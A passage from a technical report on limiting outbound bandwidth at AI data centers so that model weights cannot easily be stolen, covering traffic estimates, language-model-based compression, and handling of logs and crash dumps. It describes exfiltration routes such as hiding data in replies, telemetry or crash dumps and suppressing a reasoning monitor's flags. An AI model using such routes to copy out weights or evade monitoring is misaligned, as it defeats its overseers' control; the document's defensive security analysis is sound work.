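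Receiving data also creates some outbound traffic. Over an ordinary internet connection, a server sends back a short acknowledgment, typically for every two full packets it receives, and these total about 2% of the data received. With 20 times as much data coming in as going out, acknowledgments would add about 40% to the outbound total. The developer can reduce this by designing the link to acknowledge larger blocks.

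The companies' own use shows how quickly the mix can change. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), agents working through Codex, its coding tool, account for 99.8% of the output tokens used across the company each week. Pichai reported that token use in Google's internal developer tools rose from half a trillion a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. If a tenth of the May tokens were output, Google's developers received about 600 GB a day as token numbers. That traffic also counts toward a cap if the developers' computers are outside the boundary.

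Better software can reduce outbound traffic. When OpenAI improved how its GPT-5.6 Sol model retains its reasoning and manages context on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the model's score nearly tripled while it wrote a sixth as many tokens. A developer therefore can't forecast outbound traffic from the number of agents alone.

### The published estimates, redone

Rinberg's figure of 1 TB a day for OpenAI is based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. OpenRouter was handling about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg converted that to 500 GB at 2 bytes per token, assumed that half was output, and guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much, which gives 1 TB. But a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 TB, so the estimate should have been 4 TB.

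Two of the other assumptions also look wrong, in opposite directions. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts traffic on OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day. That is more than eight times OpenRouter's volume, and it excludes ChatGPT. But OpenRouter's counts include prompts, according to the full study, also called *State of AI* (2026), and Rinberg suspected that output was less than half of the tokens. A reader of Rinberg's post suggested 10%, based on OpenRouter's data. At that share, OpenAI's API sent out about 1.7 TB a day in October 2025, so Rinberg's total was reasonable for that time.

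The same reader made a separate estimate from Google's figures. Google processed about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025, twice as many as in May. The reader counted a tenth of those tokens at 2 bytes each, which gives about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB for each of ten assumed data centers. The reader then assumed that the volume would keep doubling every two months, growing 16-fold in eight months, and settled on 1 to 10 TB a day per data center. The estimate for model weights, also 1 to 10 TB, came from Musk's parameter counts for the Grok models and a February 2026 Anthropic report that mentions "multi-terabyte model weights".

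Growth turned out to be slower. In May 2026, Pichai gave a figure of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, 3.2 times the July figure from ten months earlier. Google's API traffic has kept rising since then. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that it rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later. Asplund (2026), in *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, put OpenRouter's traffic above 3 trillion tokens a day by June 2026 and attributed the growth in demand to agents.

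The next table converts these totals to bytes, assuming that 10% of tokens are output. If the true share is 5%, about what Rinberg's colleagues reported, every estimate halves.

| Service and date | Tokens processed a day | Output as token numbers | Output as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2025 | 1 trillion | 0.2 TB a day | 0.4 TB a day |
| OpenRouter, June 2026 | 3 trillion | 0.6 TB a day | 1.2 TB a day |
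| OpenAI API, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1.7 TB a day | 3.4 TB a day |
| Google API, third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | 9.2 TB a day | 18 TB a day |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 21 TB a day | 43 TB a day |

If OpenAI's API has grown as fast as Google's since October 2025, about 4.6-fold, it now sends out roughly 8 TB a day as token numbers. ChatGPT adds an unknown amount. OpenAI reports more than a billion active users. One page of plain text per user per day would total 3 TB a day, and ten pages would total 30 TB.

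Google's 21 TB a day, divided among ten data centers, comes to 2.1 TB each, which is within the reader's range. At that rate, stealing a model from one site would take at least 11 hours if the model is 1 TB and about five days if it is 10 TB. A thief with access to all ten sites would need only one to 11 hours. Google's total also covers many models, including those that write summaries in its search engine, but only the replies from servers that hold the protected weights have to fit under their cap.

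### A model's size and its lifetime output

To estimate how much text a model generates over its working life, Greenblatt argued that a developer's best model is unlikely to process more than ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as it did in training, because with heavier use the developer would do better to spend more on training a better model. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a training budget produces the best model with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If the model then processes as many tokens in use as in training, and 5 to 10% of them are output, it generates one to two tokens per parameter. If it processes a hundred times as many, it generates 100 to 200.

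Greenblatt compared the size of a then-hypothetical GPT-6's weights with the amount of text it might send to users. The calculation takes GPT-4's compressed weights as 1 TB and assumes that each generation's model is ten times larger and trains for ten times as long, which uses 100 times as much computing. GPT-6's weights would then take up 100 TB. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, the output would be 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or 1,600 TB when stored as token numbers, 16 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt hoped that compression might reduce each token to 0.1 bits, which would shrink the output to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

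Greenblatt later added an estimate based on a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If a tenth of those came from GPT-4, it generated about 2 trillion tokens in six months. If output grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would generate 200 trillion.

Greenblatt's forecast of use was quite close by a rough estimate from Google's API, though the forecast was for a different company. Tunguz (2026) reported that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter come from models below the state of the art, which leaves 16% for the best models. If Google's best model has the same share of the tokens on Google's API, and a tenth of its tokens are output, it generates about 134 trillion output tokens in six months. The forecast of model size was much too high, judging by the few public sizes. Grok-4 takes up about 3 TB at 8 bits per parameter,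 and Musk's figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok-5 gives 6 TB.

The 134 trillion tokens would take up 268 TB if sent as token numbers, which is 45 to 90 times the size of such a model. That agrees with Greenblatt's claim that output would exceed the weights by no more than a few orders of magnitude. Greenblatt's most optimistic compression, to 0.1 bits per token, would reduce the output to 1.7 TB, less than the full weights. But a thief might settle for a copy at 2 bits per parameter, which would take up only 0.75 to 1.5 TB. Even with that compression, a cap that served six months of demand would let the smaller copy out just within the six months.

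Greenblatt became more doubtful after OpenAI released its o1 models, which reason at length before answering. When models use a lot of computing to answer, developers have a reason to make them smaller. From o1-mini's speed of 220 tokens per second, Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence, that it had about 100 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 100 GB, which a thief could take in 2.4 hours under a cap of 1 TB a day. Greenblatt considered this only a partial setback, since users don't need to receive the reasoning. OpenAI probably used more computing for each token that o1 and o3 sent to users than it had with the original GPT-4.

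The largest models are no longer shrinking. Grok-5, at 6 trillion parameters, would be about three times the size commonly reported for GPT-4. Use has grown far faster than model size. Pichai reported that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across all its products in 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in 2026, a 330-fold increase. Greenblatt's concern about size now applies mainly to the cheaper models, which handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter.

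A developer can use that split by giving its best model a boundary of its own. If that model produces 16% of the reference site's output, its servers need to send only 160 GB a day, and the minimum theft time for the 1 TB file rises from one day to about six. A cheaper 100 GB model whose servers send the remaining 840 GB a day could still be stolen in under three hours, but that may be acceptable if rivals already offer something as good.

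### Peaks and spare capacity

These estimates are averages, but a cap has to allow for the busiest moments. At the reference site, a cap on speed alone has to allow the peak rate of 278 megabits per second at all times. Outside the four peak hours, users need only 56 megabits per second. The unused 222 could carry 1 TB in ten hours, so a thief who started just after the daily peak could take the whole file before the next peak without delaying any replies. A 2-bit copy would take two and a half hours.

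Customers' requests would fail during a theft, and so alert them, only if the thief used more than the spare capacity that the limit leaves for spikes in demand. The reader who first suggested to Rinberg that customers would notice a theft added that the traffic an attacker can use unnoticed depends on how far the limit exceeds normal demand, and Rinberg agreed.

Adding a daily volume limit to the speed limit removes most of the spare capacity. Some remains because the volume limit has to allow for the busiest days. If the busiest day of the year brings 30% more traffic than usual, the limit has to be 1.3 TB. On an ordinary day that leaves 300 GB for a thief, who would need a little over three days to take the full file and 20 hours to take a 2-bit copy. Separate limits for each hour would follow demand more closely, provided that demand follows a predictable hourly pattern.

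The cap also needs headroom for growth. Google's API traffic rose 40% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. Such growth could continue, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the reference site expected 40% growth a quarter and set its cap quarterly, it would start each quarter with 400 GB a day unused, enough for a thief to take the full file in two and a half days. Revising the cap monthly would reduce the initial surplus to about 120 GB a day.

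To set these limits, the developer needs to measure its own traffic at the boundary, including all overhead. The averaging period matters as much as the total, because a daily average hides the evening peak and an hourly average hides bursts that last a few seconds. Servers can smooth out short bursts by briefly delaying replies, so the cap doesn't have to allow for every burst. But it must cover the evening peak unless the developer can send some of those requests to a site in another time zone.

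## Reducing the data that has to leave

A developer cannot set a cap below the traffic its users need, but it can reduce that traffic by encoding the same replies in fewer bits, making replies shorter, or keeping more of what the model writes inside the boundary. Encoding replies more efficiently is the least intrusive option because users still receive exactly the text the model wrote. The best-known method is arithmetic coding, an old compression technique that works unusually well with language models.

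### Arithmetic coding from scratch

A good compressor gives short codes to likely messages and long codes to unlikely ones, so it needs a good estimate of what is likely. Claude Shannon used this link between prediction and compression in 1951 to estimate how much information English carries, as *LLMZip* (2023) recounts. Language models can provide that estimate because they learn to predict the next token.

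Arithmetic coding represents a whole message as a range of numbers between 0 and 1. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes how the range narrows token by token. The model first divides the range among all possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. The encoder keeps the actual first token's part, divides it among the possible second tokens, and so on. At the end it sends a number from the final range.

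Suppose a user asks which city to visit, and the reply is "New York City", in three tokens. With some invented probabilities, the coding goes like this:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Range after this token | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.125 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 3 |
| York | 0.96 | 0.5 to 0.62 | 0.06 |
| City | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.56 | 1 |

A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, according to *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026). "York" takes almost no bits, because the model gave it a probability close to 1 after "New". The reply's three tokens take 4.06 bits in total. Every binary number that begins 0.10000 lies inside the final range, so the encoder can send the five digits 10000. The reply would take 104 bits as plain text, or 51 bits as three token numbers of 17 bits each.

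To decode the message, the receiver runs the same model. The number falls in the range for "New", so that is the first token. The receiver gives "New" to the model, gets the probabilities for the next token and repeats the process. A real message also needs a token to mark its end. According to the formula in *Information Capacity* (2025), rounding to whole bits adds less than two bits to a message, which hardly matters for a reply of several hundred tokens.

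The method also works on data other than text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, to compress speech recordings to 16.4% of their raw size. FLAC, a format designed for audio, compressed them to 30.3%. But raw recordings of this kind typically take 256 kilobits per second, so at 16.4% they would still take about 42 kilobits per second. Ordinary audio formats that discard some detail need less than that, so a site that sends speech would gain little.

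### Greenblatt's inner and outer sites

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research built a serving system around this method. An inner site holds the strong model, and an outer site deals with users. Both hold the same weak model, which they use only for compression. A request passes through four steps:

1. The outer site gives the request an ID and sends it to the inner site. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the outer site also sends a seed, a number from which both sites can generate the same random choices.
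2. The strong model writes a reply.
3. The inner site encodes the reply using the weak model's predictions, then sends out the code and the ID.
4. The outer site decodes the reply with its own copy of the weak model and passes it to the user.

Only the third step uses outbound capacity. The developer has to assume that someone will steal the weak model, since it sits outside the boundary. Greenblatt suggested using an open model or an older one, such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 when the model being protected is GPT-5.

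The purpose of the seed is clearest from the average cost of a token. If the strong model's probabilities are P and the weak model's are Q, that cost is

H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q) bits

H(P) measures how unpredictable the strong model's choices are even to someone who knows its probabilities. KL(P ‖ Q) is the extra data needed because the weak model's predictions are less accurate. A shared seed could remove most of H(P), because both sites would draw the same random numbers and often pick the same token. Greenblatt was unsure exactly how such a scheme should work but expected the remaining data to be about equal to KL(P ‖ Q).

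Training either model can reduce the second term. The developer can train the weak model to imitate the strong one, and train the strong model to write short replies that stay close to what the weak model predicts. Training the strong model this way risks removing the differences in its answers that make it worth paying for. Greenblatt proposed a penalty that would weigh saved bits against lost performance.

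Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the post, using the Pythia family of open models. Roger trained a large model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, then trained a smaller model to imitate the large model's replies. The smaller model could encode new replies in less than 1 bit per token. Compression improved as both models grew and the size gap between them stayed fixed, but Greenblatt thought the encoding was unlikely to get below 0.1 bits per token without further measures.

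The large model in this test always chose its most probable token, which makes H(P) zero, whereas most chat services use some randomness. The result therefore shows how well a weak model can imitate a strong one, but not whether a shared seed would work as hoped.

Greater compression also makes overhead a larger share of each message. In the batching scheme from the previous section, one message carries ten tokens for each of 128 users. At 1.4 bits per token, the content shrinks to 224 bytes, and headers and encryption add about 80 bytes, or roughly a third. At 0.1 bits per token, the content is only 16 bytes, so the same overhead is five times the size of the content. Greenblatt assumed that the developer would write its own network protocol to avoid this.

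### Adapters for different subjects

Rinberg and four co-authors measured how well lossless coding compresses real conversations, and *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* summarizes their results. Their weak model was Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They used LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, two large collections of conversations between people and chatbots, and sorted each collection into ten groups by subject. For each group they trained a low-rank adapter, then used it to compress text that was not in its training data.

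On LMSYS-Chat, the common program gzip reached an average compression ratio of 0.44, and Mistral-7B alone reached 0.18. With the right adapter, Mistral-7B's ratio fell to 0.09. The ratio for code improved most, from 0.28 to 0.10, while the ratio for fiction and roleplay fell from 0.11 to 0.05. On WildChat, the adapters reduced the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10.

Adapters for the wrong subject still lowered the average compression ratio for LMSYS-Chat to 0.13, so more than half of the improvement came from learning how chatbots write in general. A developer could probably do better by training the weak model on replies from its own strong model, as Greenblatt proposed. Adapters helped much less with Wikipedia articles, lowering their ratio from 0.176 to 0.148, although the articles were initially about as compressible as the conversations.

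Both sites have to use the same adapter. They can each choose it from the user's prompt, which both already have. This method picked the right subject only 55% of the time, but its ratio of 0.097 was only slightly higher than the 0.092 achieved by using the reply as well. The inner site could instead use both the prompt and the reply, then send the outer site 4 bits to identify which of the ten adapters it chose. This would save about 0.08 bits per token, offsetting the extra 4 bits after about 50 tokens.

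A harder problem is that the decoder must reproduce the encoder's probabilities exactly on a different machine. The same model can give slightly different numbers on different chips or when it handles different numbers of requests at once. If this produces even one wrong token, it changes the text that every later prediction depends on, and the rest of the reply may come out as nonsense. Many earlier experiments avoided the problem by compressing and decompressing on the same machine.

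Identical hardware and software at both sites can prevent most mismatches. Another option is to send extra bits that correct small differences. Rinberg's team tried this on 86,840 tokens of highly repetitive text and needed 0.75 bits per token, against a theoretical minimum of 0.45. The outer site could also check each reply against a short checksum and, if the check failed, request the reply again as plain token numbers. If 1% of replies failed, resending them would add about 0.17 bits per token.

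### What the ratios are relative to

English takes about 32 bits per token as plain text but only 15 to 17 bits as token numbers. The compression ratio, which is compressed size divided by original size, is therefore about half as large when the original is measured as plain text. *LLMZip* estimated that LLaMA-7B could encode English in 0.709 bits per character, which is 0.09 of the plain text size or about 0.19 of the token number size.

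This difference explains most of the gap between two sets of results. Rinberg's post cites earlier work that compressed Wikipedia to about 10% of its size, while the new experiments only reached a ratio of 0.176 without adapters. The team attributed the gap to different models and test conditions. But they calculated that ratio against 15 bits per token, so 0.176 is about 2.6 bits per token, or 8% of the size of the plain text, which is as good as the earlier work.

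The post's claimed gain in theft time holds because its lossless compression ratios are relative to token numbers. Rinberg's estimate of 1 TB a day uses the same baseline, at 2 bytes per token. If the ratios were relative to plain text, which takes up about twice as much space, the gain would be roughly half what the post claims. The adapters reach about 1.4 bits per token, which shrinks 500 billion tokens from 1 TB to about 90 GB.

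If the reference site's 1 TB is plain text instead, it contains only 250 billion tokens, which compress to 45 GB. Stealing the full file would then take at least 22 days rather than 11. The doubling comes entirely from sending token numbers in place of letters, which doesn't require a weak model.

### Shorter replies

Users often need the content of a reply more than its exact wording. Rinberg's team asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to solve 90 competition mathematics problems, then rewrite each solution "as succinctly as possible" while keeping enough information to infer the answer. Arithmetic coding alone compressed the solutions to 7.3% of their original size. Rewriting them first reduced this to 3.9%, and choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites reduced it to 3.4%.

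The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but their compressed size fell only by half. Stock phrases such as "Therefore" and "Step 1" already compress to few bits, so removing them saves little. The remaining text is dense with equations and variable names that the weak model can't easily predict.

The shorter solutions save data but are somewhat harder to read. The team checked whether a model could still recover the answer from them, but did not ask people whether they could follow them. The team also tested only mathematics and short programming tasks, where a correct answer is easy to recognize. The results may not apply to requests for advice or fiction, which have no single answer to preserve.

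One reader of the post suggested letting the strong model do the difficult work in as few tokens as possible, while a weak model writes the final reply. The weak model could expand a terse solution into ordinary prose at the outer site without using outbound capacity. It could also introduce mistakes, which users would blame on the strong model.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

Rinberg's team extended the idea with a protocol based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary tries to solve a problem, then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether a certain step is right. The strong model answers them, and the small model revises its solution. Only the answers, 10 bits in total, have to leave the boundary. A typical Opus solution to a competition mathematics problem takes about 18,000 bits as token numbers, so the ratio of the answers' size to the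 solution's is about 0.0006. Across the eight sets of problems tested, this ratio ranged from 0.0006 to 0.004.

The inner site can generate the questions itself by running an identical copy of the small model. If the two copies might produce different outputs, the outer site can send in the questions instead.

The team used Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, to ask the questions and Opus to answer them. The main measure was how many problems Haiku got right after the exchange, out of those that Opus had solved and Haiku had missed. As a control, Haiku also answered its own questions.

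| Problem set | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 29% | 28% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 7% | 8% |

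The protocol recovered 23 to 72% of the gap between the models on the sets in the first five rows, which the team classed as easier, and 7 to 38% on the other three. The 72% comes from only 12 problems.

Haiku achieved most of this success without Opus's answers. In the control, where Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered about 107 of the 557 problems, compared with about 118 when Opus answered them. The ten bits from Opus therefore recovered about 2% of the problems, and the rest of the benefit came from Haiku rechecking its work. When Opus also wrote the questions, the total rose to about 141. But those questions would have to cross the boundary too, so this result shows only what a better questioner might achieve.

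Ten bits can also be enough to send an answer directly. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which fits in 10 bits. Opus could have sent its final answer and been right on all 34 of these problems, while asking questions recovered 7%. GPQA has four choices per question, so each answer takes 2 bits. The protocol makes more sense for open-ended work, which the team did not test.

In one common failure, Haiku checked each step of a solution that was wrong from the start, and Opus confirmed the steps one by one. In another, Haiku misunderstood the problem too badly to ask anything useful. On programming problems, it asked about type hints and error handling when the bug was elsewhere. A small model that lacks a key fact may have no useful question to ask, and raising the number of questions to 100 brought only small and inconsistent gains. On the six more routine sets, the exchange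 also made up to 11% of the answers that had been right wrong.

Rinberg says the protocol is not ready for production. The proposed safeguard is to fall back on arithmetic coding whenever the strong model detects that the small one has failed, but failure is hard to detect without an answer key. In one test, a model graded Haiku's revised solutions and accepted 99% of those in algebra, although only 36% were correct. A service built this way would send users many wrong answers without detecting the errors.

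### Theft times after compression

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* converts these results into the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from a site that sends 1 TB a day. The last column below adds the time for a copy compressed to 2 bits per parameter.

| Method | Compression ratio | Full 1 TB file | 2-bit copy (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 day | 6 hours |
| Weak model alone | 0.18 | 5 days | 30 hours |
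| Weak model with adapters | 0.09 | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| Succinct rewriting | about 0.03 | 20 days | 5 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 days | 2 months |

The 20-day estimate is cautious, since a ratio of 0.03 would give 33 days. The 250-day estimate uses the worst ratio in the range but assumes the protocol works on every request. If one reply in ten needed lossless coding at a ratio of 0.09, the average ratio would be about 0.013 and the theft would take 79 days. If the protocol succeeded on only 21% of replies, as it did on the problems above, the theft would take 14 days, barely longer than with adapters alone.

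For a public chat service, the well-supported figure is about ten days. This assumes the developer lowers the cap to the average compressed traffic, with no allowance for peaks. A cap set at twice that average would halve each of these times.

Compression could also help the developer detect thieves who hide data in ordinary replies. In Brown and colleagues' worked example, the attacker hides up to 5 bits in each word. At 1.4 bits per token, an ordinary reply compresses to about 1.9 bits per word, so a reply with 5 hidden bits per word would be at least two and a half times as large after compression. The developer could look for accounts whose replies compress unusually badly.

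An attacker who controls the inner site's encoder could do better by sending the stolen data in encrypted form. Encrypted data looks like a random string of bits, which the outer site's decoder would turn into fluent text in the weak model's style. The attacker would receive that text through their account and convert it back into the stolen data. The replies would compress normally and might look harmless, although they would not answer the questions very well. Compression therefore reduces the total data that can leave, but it may raise the share that a thief can use.

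### Text that can stay inside

Servers can send less data by withholding text that nobody outside needs. Greenblatt and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues both recommend keeping a model's reasoning inside the boundary. If a model writes nine reasoning tokens for every token of its reply, withholding them cuts the traffic to a tenth. This saving is as large as the one from adapters, and the two can be combined. But a service that already hides its reasoning would save nothing more this way.

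Keeping the model's reasoning inside the boundary stops users from seeing how it reached its answer. It also weakens oversight if the people who review the reasoning work outside. Greenblatt proposed storing all the reasoning inside, having another AI monitor it, and sending out only what the monitor flags. If the monitor flagged 1% of the reasoning in this example, traffic would rise by 9%. But the monitor also runs inside the boundary, so an attacker who controls the servers might be able to suppress its flags. Staff could guard against this by going inside to read a random sample of the reasoning.

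Withholding reasoning also complicates long tasks. An agent may need its earlier reasoning, so the inner site has to store it under an ID that later requests can include.

Beth Barnes suggested to Greenblatt that the model could write several candidate answers inside the boundary and send out only the best. This reduces outbound traffic if the developer would otherwise have sent all the candidates out for selection. Ten candidates require about ten times as much computing as one, and reviewers outside never see the rejected answers, which might include the most worrying. Greenblatt wanted the developer to store and monitor the rejected answers too.

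The inner site could instead generate several answers and choose the one that compresses best. On competition mathematics, choosing from ten samples lowered the compression ratio from 0.073 to 0.063, a small reduction for so much extra computing. Accuracy changed by no more than a few percentage points, but the team warned that the method might favor terse or formulaic answers.

Research often produces far more text than anyone reads. Thiergart and colleagues advise processing such output inside the enclave, by aggregating results or extracting only the necessary information. Suppose a test puts 10,000 questions to a model and each answer runs to 500 tokens. The answers take 10 MB when stored as token numbers, but marking all of them right or wrong takes only 1.25 KB in total. Researchers who receive only the marks cannot tell whether the grading was faulty or the model found a way to cheat,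 so they need some way to read the answers behind a surprising score.

The draft also suggests that the protected model could send out high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out. A plan of 1,000 tokens might replace 100,000 tokens of code and notes. The developer then depends on the weaker models to do the work well, and the protected model gets no information about their mistakes unless someone sends the results back in.

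### Moving heavy users closer to the model

A developer's own researchers may use its models more heavily than any customer. Greenblatt proposed giving them an intermediate site next to the inner one, with its own upload limit. Researchers could receive large amounts of model output there as long as little of it left the site. The developer could also offer subsidies to outside customers with heavy workloads to move their computers there.

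Suppose 60% of the reference site's output goes to internal researchers. If they move to the intermediate site, the traffic that has to leave falls from 1 TB a day to 400 GB, plus any results the researchers send out. Lossless coding at a ratio of 0.09 reduces the 400 GB to 36 GB. With a cap of 36 GB a day, stealing a 2-bit copy of the weights takes a week, and the site would meet that cap without shortening any customer's reply or making it less accurate.

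That delay depends on the limit at the intermediate site's outer edge. Uncompressed output for researchers would flow from the inner site at 600 GB a day, so a thief could assemble a 2-bit copy of the weights at the intermediate site in ten hours. Many more people would use the machines there, and some of them might carry the copy out on a drive. The developer would therefore have to guard the intermediate site almost as closely as the inner one.

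The SL5 draft also recommends placing systems that need large amounts of data inside the weight enclave, where their traffic never reaches the boundary. But it also calls for as little software as possible in the enclave and requires all code that runs there to be tested and digitally signed. This would slow down researchers who change their code many times a day. The draft therefore keeps experiments run by AI models outside the enclave and reserves the inside for work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training or studying a model's internal workings.

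Rinberg imagines extending this layout to several tiers, with the most capable model at the center under the tightest limit and weaker models in each tier around it. Each tier would compress text with its own model, so the same reply would take the fewest bits at the center and more bits farther out. Rinberg thinks a developer could build the lossless version today. The tiers would be worth building only if more capable models are also more dangerous if stolen. If every model above some level of capability is equally dangerous, the outer tiers need limits as strict as the center's, and their weaker models make those limits harder to meet.

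## Handling logs, checkpoints and copies of the weights

Besides replies to users, a data center's servers send out logs, performance measurements and text for administrators' screens, and many copy large files to storage elsewhere. All of this counts toward an outbound cap, so a developer has to find out what its servers send and why. In its full report on ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that introducing caps had forced it to understand these flows, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

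The next table gives rough sizes for the reference site, assuming it has 10,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) in 1,250 servers and also trains a trillion-parameter model.

| Flow | Size if the site sent everything | What has to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Request logs | 21 TB a day | Nothing beyond the replies |
| Performance measurements | 45 GB a day | Summaries, about 50 MB a day |
| Crash dumps | 23 TB a day | Error codes |
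| Administrator sessions | 500 MB a day | Most of it |
| Checkpoints | 500 TB a day | Nothing |
| Off-site backups | 14 TB each | An occasional copy |
| New weights for other sites | 1 TB per site | One copy per site |

### Request logs

A request log records what users asked and what the model replied. The reference site sends 1 TB of replies a day, which is 500 million replies at the average of 2 KB per message that Rinberg and colleagues assume. If requests take up 20 times as much data as replies, a full log comes to 21 TB a day. Inference servers that sent this log to outside storage would need 22 times the outbound capacity they need for replies alone.

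The inference servers don't have to send out logs of requests and replies, because this traffic already passes through the machine that connects them to users. In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, that machine keeps the log, along with the model release, code version and random seed behind each reply. If the machine sits outside the boundary and chooses the seed itself, logging uses almost no outbound capacity. An attacker who controls only the inference servers can't erase the log, so the developer can later use it to check replies for hidden data.

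This log leaves out reasoning that the servers withhold from users. If the model produces nine reasoning tokens for every reply token, storing the reasoning inside, as Greenblatt proposed, would take 9 TB a day, or about 3.3 petabytes (PB, thousands of terabytes) a year.

### Measurements, crash dumps and administrator sessions

Engineers use measurements such as temperature, memory use and network errors to keep servers running. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a cluster in which 504 GPUs trained a 102-billion-parameter model. The cluster's 63 servers recorded about 751 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds. This produced 126 GB of data in 55 days, or 4.5 MB per GPU per day. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce 45 GB a day. That is less than 5% of a 1 TB cap, but more than the 36 GB a day that the reference site might cut its replies to.

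Site-wide summaries would take far less data, about 52 MB a day to send the average, highest and lowest value of each measurement every 30 seconds. But summaries can hide the faults engineers are looking for. Lablup looked for failing servers by comparing each one with the 59 others running the same job, and found that no single measurement stood out across all types of failure. A program inside the boundary could make the same comparison and send out only the names of servers that differ from the rest.

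Keeping the details inside the boundary also makes it harder for other companies to help. Five organizations shared the measurements from Lablup's cluster. When training took more than eight hours to start, they traced the problem by comparing data from the application, the network and the storage system, and cut the startup time to under eight minutes. Under a tight cap, some of their engineers would have had to work inside the boundary.

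NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, a guide for running confidential AI services, advises giving operators signals about health, capacity and failures, but no prompts, replies, weights or keys. This prevents accidental leaks, but an attacker who controls a server can still hide stolen data in the last digits of a temperature reading, so measurements have to count toward the cap. Rounding also helps, because a temperature in whole degrees needs only about 7 bits, while software often sends it as a 64-bit number.

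A crash dump is a copy of a server's memory that engineers use to find out why it failed. Each server in Lablup's cluster has eight GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, plus 2.2 TB of ordinary memory, so a full dump could reach 3.7 TB. If an inference server of this size held the reference site's model, a full dump would contain all the model's weights. A developer who exempted crash dumps from the cap would let an attacker steal the model by crashing one server.

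The dumps would also be too large to send. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days. At the same rate per server, 1,250 servers would have about six failures a day between them, and the dumps would total 23 TB. Engineers can analyze the dumps inside, and for many faults they need only the numeric code that the GPU's software reports. Code 79, for example, means a server has lost contact with a GPU and needs a reboot, while code 31 means restarting the job is enough.

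Administrators' remote sessions should be "tiny in aggregate", as Greenblatt put it. If 50 administrators each receive 10 MB of text a day, their sessions total 500 MB. But the software they use can usually copy files too, so a session exempt from the cap could send out the full 1 TB weights file in 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Under a separate limit of 500 MB a day for all sessions, even a copy compressed to 2 bits per weight would take 500 days.

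A developer can also give administrators fewer reasons to log in. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves. NVIDIA's guide allows an operator to restart or replace a failed virtual machine in an emergency, but the operator gets no unencrypted keys and cannot bypass the protections by logging in.

### Keeping logs inside or sending them out

Servers also keep system logs of events such as logins, program starts and file access, and investigators need these logs after a break-in. Suppose each of the 1,250 servers writes 100 MB of them a day, or 125 GB in total. Logs that stay on the servers use no outbound capacity, but an intruder who controls the servers can erase them. If the servers send the logs out, the intruder can send pieces of the weights in their place, and could get a 2-bit copy out in two days.

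| What the developer does with system logs | Outbound data per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everything out | 125 GB | Gives a thief a large channel |
| Leaves them on the servers | None | An intruder can erase them |
| Moves them to a separate log server inside | None | Investigators have to work inside |
| Sends a random 1% | 1.25 GB | Misses most rare events |
| Sends a million fixed-format events | 32 MB | Omits details that have no field |
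| Sends a fingerprint every minute | 46 KB | Shows only that someone changed the log |

A separate log server protects the evidence only if an intruder on the other machines can't get into it. A one-way link, whose hardware has no return path, can ensure this. It lets the inference servers add entries but not read or delete old ones. An intruder can still write false entries. They can also stop the logging, so the log server should raise an alarm when a machine stops sending entries.

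With a fixed format, each event has a few short fields, and a device at the boundary rejects anything that doesn't fit. NVIDIA's guide lists suitable fields for one kind of security event, including the machine's identity, its software version, the time, the decision and the reason for any failure. At 32 bytes per event, a million events take 32 MB. A thief who replaced all of them with stolen data would need 21 years to send out a 2-bit copy of the weights.

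Sampling works only if the intruder can't influence which entries leave, so the log server should choose the sample, not the machines it records. Rinberg and colleagues likewise assume that an intruder can't influence which replies they select for checking. Sampling suits bulky records such as reasoning, though 1% of the reference site's 9 TB a day would still be 90 GB. It is a poor way to catch a single suspicious login, which a 1% sample would miss 99 times out of 100.

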